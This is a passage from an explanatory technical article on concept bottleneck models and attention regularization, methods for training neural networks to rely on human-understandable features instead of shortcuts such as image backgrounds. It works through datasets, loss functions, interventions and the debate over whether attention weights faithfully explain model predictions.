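# Concept bottlenecks and attention regularization: training models to rely on features people understand

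## What problem are concept bottlenecks and attention regularization meant to solve?

Concept bottlenecks and attention regularization are two ways of training a neural network to base its answers on features a person would recognize as relevant. Both are meant to address the problem of a network giving the right answer for a bad reason. This is easiest to see in image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) describe a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams. CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, names the bird correctly by relying on the water around it. They found this by grouping the image into regions, cutting the model off from one region at a time and measuring how far the match between picture and name fell. They also found the reverse case,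 in which CLIP called a jaguar a cheetah although the evidence came from the animal itself.

In an accuracy score, the ouzel counts as a success and the jaguar as a failure. Even a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The CounterAnimals dataset divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is meant to expose reliance on backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the share that Agarwal and colleagues could attribute to the background was almost the same in both sets, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most failures, CLIP confused categories that look similar.

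Researchers get a cleaner measurement when they control the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. In the training part of this dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images (weighted to match the training mix), but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the same type of network, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, got 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. When they removed the 240 of 4,795 training images that break the pattern, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. Large general-purpose models have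 this weakness too. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% on the worst group when explicitly told to ignore the background.

Researchers call a feature like the water, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, a shortcut, a spurious correlation, or a confounder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also lists the term "Clever Hans behaviour".

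### Two constraints

A concept bottleneck restricts which features a model can use to make its decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and revived an older idea for modern networks. The designer starts with a list of concepts, which are features people have names for, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". One part of the model, the concept predictor g, turns the input x into a score for each concept. The other part, the label predictor f, computes the answer from those concept scores alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray, a concept bottleneck, unlike an ordinary network, lets her overwrite that score and see whether the predicted severity of the arthritis changes. This is called an intervention.

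Attention regularization restricts which parts of the input a model uses as evidence. Many networks compute a weight for each part of the input, and the designer adds a training penalty that grows as those weights move away from a target. The target is often a rationale, the words or image regions that a person marked as the reason for the label. For the ouzel, the rationale would cover the bird and leave out the stream. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) shows the need for such a method with photographs that a vision transformer, a network built around such weights, classifies correctly and with high confidence while the weights are concentrated on the background.

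Some models combine concept bottlenecks with attention regularization because each method leaves a different gap. A bottleneck does not control how the concept predictor arrives at its scores. The predictor could base its score for "webbed feet" on the water, and it would mostly be right on test photographs that show birds against their usual backgrounds. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a skewed validation set can hide this problem, because a model that has learned spurious correlations may still show high concept accuracy. Attention regularization can keep the attention weights on the bird and still not show whether the network used the beak's shape, the bird's size or the color of its wings. A hybrid model uses named concepts and also restricts which part of the input it can use to predict each one. This is meant to let a person check both the feature and its location, and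 to reduce the effect of irrelevant variation elsewhere in the picture.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups concept-based and attention-based designs together as networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Post-hoc methods explain a finished network from the outside, and Ji and colleagues argue that these methods struggle to capture how the network actually processed the input. Building explanations into the network also lets designers train the explanation itself.

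### Layers, losses and attention weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. The next layer takes the result. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. A regularization term is a penalty that the designer adds to the loss to push training towards some further property:

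total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. One standard penalty, the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small but does not prevent the network from relying on shortcuts. When Sagawa and colleagues raised λ for this penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds, ordinary training still gave 95.7% average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training image, and the ones it failed to fit were mostly the rare ones. With the same penalty, training that minimized the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss reached 84.6% on the worst group. That procedure requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and record it for every training image. Attention regularization instead applies a penalty to how the network weights the parts of the input.

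Attention is the computation that produces this weighting. Its now standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The network divides its input into parts, such as word fragments or square patches of an image, and computes three vectors for each part: a query, a key and a value. It then combines them:

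Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables whose rows are the queries, the keys and the values. The superscript T swaps K's rows and columns, so that QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The number d is the length of each query and key. Softmax turns a row of scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total, so the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives, for each query, an average of the values weighted by these attention weights.

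Without the division by √d, scores would tend to grow with d, the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. The original transformer used d = 64, so without the division the three scores above would be 16, 8 and 0, and the top weight would exceed 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that at such extremes the gradients, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters, become too small to be useful.

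Attention weights are hard to read as a map of what the model used, partly because there are many such maps. The encoder of the original transformer, the half that processes the input, has six layers with eight attention computations each, so it produces 48 maps for a single sentence. Also, after the first layer, each position already contains information from other positions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested the extent of this mixing in image classifiers. They ran each network on pairs of images with and without a visual cue, such as a background, and replaced the internal state at the cue's location with the state from the cue-free image, one layer at a time. The replacement largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but did little in later ones, because the original location no longer controlled that effect. A low weight on a background patch deep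 in the network is therefore weak evidence that the background no longer affects the prediction.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

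Suppose a network labels every bird in front of water a waterbird, and it is shown a photograph of a gull on a lake. "It has webbed feet" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its answer, because the network didn't use the feet. A faithful explanation would be that the lower half of the picture is water, which few people would accept as a reason for calling anything a waterbird. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning.

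*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often score plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble highlights that people marked. Attention regularization with human rationales trains the model to produce that resemblance, so a close match afterwards shows that the training worked but doesn't show whether the highlights are faithful to the model's reasoning. Bottlenecks also need to be checked for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and they note that attention was called inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on it.

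People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by judging whether it looks right, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Better human performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached them. More informative tests change the input or the model and check the effect. An erasure test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, which should change the prediction. Another test randomizes the model's weights. If the explanations stay the same, they explained nothing about the model, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without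 Explaining* (2026) takes from earlier work. All such tests are still proxies, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### Birds and knees

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, is the main benchmark for concept bottlenecks. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, describes 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups such as belly color. The photographs come from Flickr, and Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of them also appear in ImageNet, the collection many networks are first trained on. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of its test images.

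*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that a single annotator judged each photograph, recording whether each attribute was present and a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The annotators were crowdworkers without expertise in birds, and one might call a belly red where another chose rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept only attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Most later work uses these class-level labels, which all photographs of a species share. The labels are consistent but sometimes wrong for a particular photograph, because the belly may be out of sight or the female may differ from the male. A network could also get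 every concept right by recognizing the species and reproducing its list of attributes.

The second dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, which they compressed to four levels. The ten clinical concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. Radiologists use such signs to assign the grade, so the task suits a bottleneck. The concept labels are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different concepts. However, for patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, the study recorded only joint-space narrowing, and the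 dataset counts the other signs as absent.

### Four meanings of "noise"

When a method is said to resist noise, "noise" can mean random corruption, such as grain, blur or missing pixels, that has no connection to the label. It can also mean a changed background, a coherent scene that no longer goes with the label as it did in training. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained classifiers on CUB and tested them on the same 200 bird species against the Waterbirds backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 66.0% for one convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and from 89.8% to 80.8% for a large vision transformer. Some of the loss may come from the process of cutting out the birds and pasting them onto new backgrounds.

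An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to make the model err. A common method is projected gradient descent, which *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses among others. It repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss most, trimming the total change back to a fixed limit after each step. A random change of the same size usually does far less harm, so good results on random corruption are weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

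Random corruption, changed backgrounds and adversarial perturbations affect the input, while annotation noise affects the training labels. An annotator may record the wrong species or concept, or draw a rationale around the wrong region. Bottlenecks and rationale-based attention losses both require more human labels than ordinary training does, which creates more opportunities for such errors. In the Waterbirds dataset, three species are labeled as waterbirds but should be landbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). The errors also occur in the test images, and they explain why two training methods unexpectedly scored higher on a deliberately shifted version of the dataset than on the original.

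## How does a concept bottleneck layer work?

The concept bottleneck layer grew out of attribute-based models from 2009. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as "mustache", "eyeglasses" and "round jaw". A final classifier used only the attribute scores to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. This method made 23.92% fewer errors on a standard benchmark than the best earlier method. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used 85 attributes to describe 50 kinds of animals. Their system could recognize an animal it had no training pictures of, using a person's description of its attributes.

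Networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate than such systems. Koh and colleagues write that this left the impression that a model has to give up accuracy to work with named features. Their design needs only a small change to a standard network.

### Two losses and three ways to train

A concept bottleneck model is an existing network with one layer resized to k numbers, one per concept, and an added loss that pushes each number towards its annotation. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image network, to produce ten concept scores, and a small three-layer network to turn these into a severity grade. For the birds, they used a larger image network, Inception-v3, to produce 112 concept scores, and a single linear layer to turn these into a score for each of the 200 species. Every training example needs an input x, its concept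 labels c and its final label y. After training, the model predicts the concepts itself, so new inputs need no concept labels.

The concept loss L_C measures how far each predicted concept is from its annotation, and the label loss L_Y measures how far the final prediction is from the correct label. For the knees, both are squared errors. For the birds, both are cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Bird attributes are absent about nine times as often as they are present, so a model could keep its concept loss fairly low by mostly predicting "absent". Koh and colleagues gave the present cases extra weight to prevent this.

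They compared three training schemes. An independent bottleneck trains the two halves separately. The concept predictor g learns to go from images to concepts, and the label predictor f learns to go from the annotated concepts to the label, so f first meets predicted concepts when the model is in use. A sequential bottleneck trains g first and then trains f on the scores that g produces, which lets f adapt to g's mistakes. A joint bottleneck trains both halves at once on a weighted sum:

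total loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the label loss. At λ = 0, nothing ties the middle layer to the concepts, so the model is a standard network. As λ grows, the label's influence on g shrinks toward zero and the model approaches a sequential bottleneck. At intermediate values, the label loss can pull a concept score away from its annotation when that improves the final answer. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds, the values that gave the best task accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy. The two values are not comparable because the losses they weigh have different scales.

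### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

In the table below, task error for the birds is the share of test photographs assigned the wrong species. For the knees, it is the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and correct grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Lower is better throughout. A standard network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes, which are simple models fitted to predict each concept from the trained network's internal values.

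| Model | CUB task error | CUB concept error | OAI task RMSE | OAI concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |

On the knee-grading task, where the grade is based on the concepts, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard model. They also needed less data. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the examples did about as well as a standard network trained on all of them.

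On the bird photographs, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points for the joint model and almost 7 for the other two. With 112 concepts, a concept error of 0.034 means nearly four wrong concepts on an average photograph, and neighboring species may differ in only a few. The joint model recovered most of the loss by adjusting its concept scores to suit the label, and its concept error did not rise. But concept error only measures whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold, so it would not reveal leakage, in which the model uses the exact size of its scores to pass on extra information about the species.

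Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the concepts and the label side by side, with the concepts as an extra training task. It had the lowest error of all the models on the bird task, 0.162, so it would be the better way to use concept labels if accuracy were the only goal. But its label does not depend on its predicted concepts, so editing a concept does not change the label.

### Correcting a concept

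After an intervention, only the label predictor runs again. Take a model that decides whether a bird is a waterbird from two concepts, "webbed feet" with weight 2 and "flat bill" with weight 1, plus a constant (the bias) of −1.5. The concept predictor gives scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The weighted sum, called the logit, is

2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 0

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−logit), turns a logit into a probability, here 0.50. A birdwatcher sees that the feet are webbed and sets the first score to 1. The logit becomes 2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.4, and the probability rises to 0.80. The second score stays at 0.9, even if webbed feet and flat bills usually go together, because the concept predictor does not run again.

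Changing a concept's score shows how the model's answer depends on that score, not how the label depends on the concept in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score could still improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling itself would not change the disease.

In the experiments, the datasets' labels stood in for an expert's corrections. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used separate validation data to measure how much correcting each concept alone helped, then corrected the concepts in order, starting with the most helpful. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

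Correcting concepts in the bird task took an extra step, because in the sequential and joint models the label predictor receives each concept's logit instead of its probability, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore used the logits that the model had given each concept on the training images. If the concept was truly present, they inserted the 95th percentile of those values, and if it was absent, the 5th. For example, if the 95th percentile for "webbed feet" is 4, a bird with webbed feet gets a corrected logit of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing color set every wing-color score, and they set concepts to absent when the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts,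 partly because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

They suspected that the percentile rule was one reason corrections helped the sequential and joint models less than the independent one. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor receives probabilities. Its error without corrections was higher (0.224 instead of 0.199), but corrections helped it more.

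There was a similar trade-off on the knee task. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best once all ten concepts were correct. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, so corrections gave it the kind of input it was trained on. The others were trained on predicted scores, which have a different distribution.

A joint model can also fail to respond properly to corrections. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the knee X-ray task, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. With so little weight on the concept loss, the number in the "bone spur" position no longer measured bone spurs on the annotators' scale, and the label predictor had learned to use whatever it measured instead. More surprisingly, a linear label predictor benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one, although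 the two had similar accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Good task and concept accuracy are therefore not enough to predict whether corrections will work.

The effect of corrections also depends on their source. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on artificial tasks where the true concepts are known. In one setting, a CBM classified simulated robots with 84.5% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% when a perfect source corrected every uncertain concept, and fell to 83.6% when a language model supplied the corrections instead. Koh and colleagues call their own results optimistic because they assume a perfect source and, for the birds, also assume that every member of a species has the same attributes.

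### When concept labels make learning easier

Koh and colleagues worked out one simple case in which a bottleneck should need less data. The input has d independent, normally distributed entries. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of those entries plus noise with variance σC², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σY². A standard model uses linear regression to predict the label from the input. An independent bottleneck uses two linear regressions, one from input to concepts and one from concepts to label.

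Because of the noise, even the best possible predictor makes some error here. The comparison is therefore between excess errors, meaning how far each model's mean squared error lies above that minimum. As the number of training examples n grows,

excess error of the bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²)

The bound comes from dividing the bottleneck's excess error by the standard model's. The standard model fits d coefficients to labels that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σY² + σC²)/n. The first half of the bottleneck also takes d inputs, but its concept labels contain only the concept noise, so it contributes about dσC²/n. The second half fits only k coefficients and contributes at most about kσY²/n.

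With 100 input entries, 10 concepts, a label noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the excess error. Swapping the two variances raises the bound to 0.92, which guarantees a reduction of only 8%. In this setting, concept labels help when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the final labels.

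The result is about learning from noisy training labels. It assumes uncorrupted test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not apply to blurred x-rays, changed backgrounds or adversarial perturbations. (Koh and colleagues tested changed backgrounds separately, with the TravelingBirds dataset.) The derivation also assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, but real concept lists often leave something out.

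### Vectors in place of single scores

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a hard case of an incomplete concept list, built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to assign each photograph to one of 256 classes, with only six yes-or-no concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, so even perfect concept values could not separate all the classes.

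One remedy is to add unlabeled numbers to the bottleneck; what they represent is learned during training. This raised accuracy, but correcting concepts then had little effect, presumably because the label predictor could rely on the unlabeled numbers instead.

A concept embedding model (CEM) keeps all the extra capacity inside the named concepts. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the input, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent". A scoring function turns the pair into a probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

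ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 but an expert can see white wings, she sets pᵢ to 1. The label predictor then receives only the "present" vector instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths "absent". To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replaced each probability with the true value a quarter of the time during training. Without this step, the finished model responded less to corrections.

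The vectors made up for the missing concepts. On the CelebA task, the CEM was about 5% more accurate than the same kind of network trained without concepts, and on one artificial task it beat single-score bottlenecks by up to 45%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to how much information about the input passes through the bottleneck. They estimated that amount during training and found that it kept rising in the CEM but tended to fall in single-score bottlenecks.

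The vectors are also harder to read, for the same reason. In one experiment on birds, each vector had 16 entries, so the label predictor received 448 numbers for 28 concepts. The "present" vector varies with the photograph, and for the concept "has white wings", the model gave birds of the same species similar vectors. When the researchers deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, the CEM lost little accuracy, and they suggest that even the wrong vector carried useful information about the label. That protects against an expert's occasional mistake, but it also means that the probability a user sees for "white wings" is only part of what the label predictor gets from that concept. The model may not use the extra information it has room for. When a concept was missing from the list in *Measuring What Matters*, the CEM encoded it but made little use of it.

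### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Kumar and colleagues collected over 125,000 attribute labels from crowdworkers in a month for less than $5,000. Labels from radiologists cost far more, and most datasets have no concept labels at all. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore start from a finished network and leave it unchanged. To add the concept "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, which can come from a different dataset, and run them through the network. They then find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of internal vectors. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept vector v. For a new image with internal vector h, the concept score is the projection

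score = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

A linear label predictor learns from these scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero so that a person can read the rest. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so if the network is CLIP and no example images are available, its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as v.

How much performance a bottleneck loses depends on how well its concepts cover the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from example images, and to 60.0% with concepts from CLIP's text encoder. For skin lesions, a model using eight dermatological concepts came close to the original network. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, was 0.947, against 0.963 for the original. On a second set of skin images, the AUROC fell substantially,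 from 0.821 to 0.736, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues report this as a match.

To recover the lost accuracy, the researchers propose adding a second linear model that works directly on the internal vector and adds its output to the bottleneck's. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 with CLIP concepts back to 69.1%, but part of the answer no longer passes through any concept, so editing the concept weights helps less. The researchers tested such edits on ten tasks with a planted shortcut. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and the test photographs of tables did not. They set the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and scaled up the class's other weights. Over the ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the plain version and from 65.7% to 71.3% for the version with the added model, which could still get information about dogs from the internal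 vector. Such an edit applies to every future prediction, whereas an intervention on a concept score changes only one.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the list of concepts as well. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to list the most important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name and concepts that CLIP did not find in the training images. Next they trained a layer on top of an existing network, with one output per concept, so that each output rises and falls across the training images with CLIP's score for how well each image matches the concept's name. The comparison cubes both sets of values, so the images that match most strongly count most. They dropped any concept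 whose output still tracked CLIP's scores poorly on validation images, then added a final linear layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

This was the first concept bottleneck on ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy. The standard network reached 76.13%, or 74.35% with a sparse final layer, so a little under half of the loss came from sparsity and the rest from the concepts. Users can still correct single predictions. For example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and setting the score for the concept "a hat" to zero gave the right answer.

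The method gives up human control over what each score means. Asking for things commonly seen around a class can bring in features that a bottleneck should help to exclude, and a stream would be a natural answer for the water ouzel. (For CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the question about important features.) A reader could at least find "a stream" among the weights, which an ordinary network doesn't allow. The scores also inherit CLIP's weaknesses, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using real concept labels, when they exist, in specialized fields such as medicine. Correcting concepts may also become less useful. Most models in *Measuring What Matters* improved when someone corrected concepts from the true list, but some got worse with automatically generated lists.

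*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) shows that a CLIP score can be a poor measure of the concept it is named after. In pictures of cats, CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so the score for "tail" goes up even when only the cat's face is in the picture. The method merges concepts whose scores move together into a few groups, which then determine the answer. A person reads a group of related words instead of a single doubtful one. But with only eight groups for the 200 bird species, accuracy was 34.2%, and the best competing method with the same limit reached only 35.8%.

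### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides current designs into top-down ones, which start from a list of concepts, and bottom-up ones, which discover concepts in the images. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) work bottom-up and try to keep the list of concepts short. They start with unnamed patterns from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal vectors by combining a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary.

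An ordinary classifier, called the teacher, guides the selection. In each round, the method finds the inputs on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher. It then finds the parts of those inputs that matter to the teacher's answer but not to the bottleneck's, and adds the pattern active in those parts that best accounts for the remaining difference. On a task with ten easy categories, one round added a toothed-chain pattern that helped with chainsaws, and a later round added a small-sphere pattern that helped with golf balls.

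The final label predictor trains on randomly shortened versions of the list, which always keep the patterns that the method selected first. It can therefore answer from the first few patterns and stop once it is confident. It needed two patterns to reach 90% confidence on one picture of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

AnyBottle was as accurate as its teacher on four of six image datasets and came within two points on the other two. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer patterns than a linear model using the whole dictionary. It also sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 patterns, the same accuracy as a linear model that used 31,477. Skin lesions were harder, and AnyBottle needed 135 patterns to reach even 90% of its full accuracy.

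A person can check a list of a few dozen concepts, but could hardly check the 4,505 concepts of the label-free ImageNet model. Checking matters because the method selects patterns for their agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it, as Stammer and colleagues acknowledge. An automated system then proposes names for the selected patterns, and they recommend that a person review those names.

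In Koh and colleagues' design, people instead decide what each score means before training begins. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that bottlenecks should ideally support this kind of expert-written concept list. A radiologist who wants to correct "bone spur" needs a score for bone spurs, and AnyBottle may not select a pattern that corresponds to them.

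## How does attention regularization work, and does it change what a model relies on?

Attention regularization usually leaves a network's architecture alone and adds a penalty on the attention weights, scaled by λ, to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ L_attention

L_attention measures how far the attention weights are from what the designer wants. The designer needs it only during training, so the finished model can process new inputs without annotations.

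### Training attention towards a rationale

Suppose a model that classifies film reviews reads "a dreadful, boring film" and gives the four words attention weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). An annotator has marked "dreadful" and "boring" as the reason for the label "negative". To turn these marks into a target, the designer can divide a total weight of 1 equally among the marked words, which gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the attention α is from the target a:

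KL(a ‖ α) = Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / αᵢ)

Words with a target of zero contribute nothing to the sum, so the divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.6) = 0.458 − 0.091 ≈ 0.37

It would be zero if the attention matched the target exactly.

Training changes the attention weights by changing the scores that enter the softmax. The gradient of this loss with respect to each word's score is αᵢ − aᵢ, here (0.1, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "dreadful" rises and the other three fall. "Boring" loses some weight because it is above its target of one half. If the attention loss acted alone, one step of size 1 on these scores would change the weights to about (0.09, 0.27, 0.55, 0.09) and reduce the divergence to 0.26. In a real network, the gradient updates the parameters that compute the scores, so it also changes the attention on other reviews.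 The task loss also affects the same parameters.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used this loss. A common alternative is binary cross-entropy, which treats each word as a separate yes-or-no question, with aᵢ = 1 for every marked word:

−Σᵢ [aᵢ ln αᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) ln(1 − αᵢ)]

For the film review this gives 2.33. The loss can't fall below 1.39, because the two marked words share a total weight of 1 and can't both reach their targets. Some studies use the mean squared difference between weights and marks, which has the same limitation. All three losses are lowest when the marked words have equal weights and the others have none. However, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy grow without limit as a marked word's weight approaches zero, whereas the squared error for one word is never more than 1. The designer also assumes that the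 weights should be equal, since an annotator who marks two words hasn't said that they matter equally.

### Penalties that need no annotations

Unsupervised versions ask for a general property of the attention weights. One such property is low entropy, where entropy is

H(α) = −Σᵢ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when one word has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n for n words, when all weights are equal. The film review's weights have an entropy of 1.09, out of a possible 1.39. Adding entropy to the loss concentrates attention on a few words. Subtracting it spreads attention over more words, which can help if the designer worries that a single word, such as the name of an ethnic group, decides the label.

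Designers often want sparse attention, with most weights at exactly zero. The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of absolute values, has no effect here because softmax weights always sum to one. Softmax also never produces an exact zero, so designers either replace it with a function that can or have one part of the model select a few words and hide the rest from the part that classifies. None of these methods favors the right words, and neither does an entropy penalty, which is lowest when all the weight is on one word, even an uninformative one like "film".

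Another penalty acts on the vectors that attention averages. It is meant for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and compute a vector for each word, its hidden state. One set of attention weights then averages the hidden states, and a final layer classifies the average. Each hidden state also contains information from surrounding words, so a high weight at "boring" may reflect something the network read elsewhere. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, penalized the squared distance between each hidden state hₜ and the vector eₜ that represents the word itself:

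L_tying = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. A second option was to hide 15% of the words at random and train the network to predict both the hidden words and the label, which also encourages it to retain information about individual words.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Training attention weights is pointless if the weights indicate little about what the model relied on. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this is often the case in recurrent networks. They tested models that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

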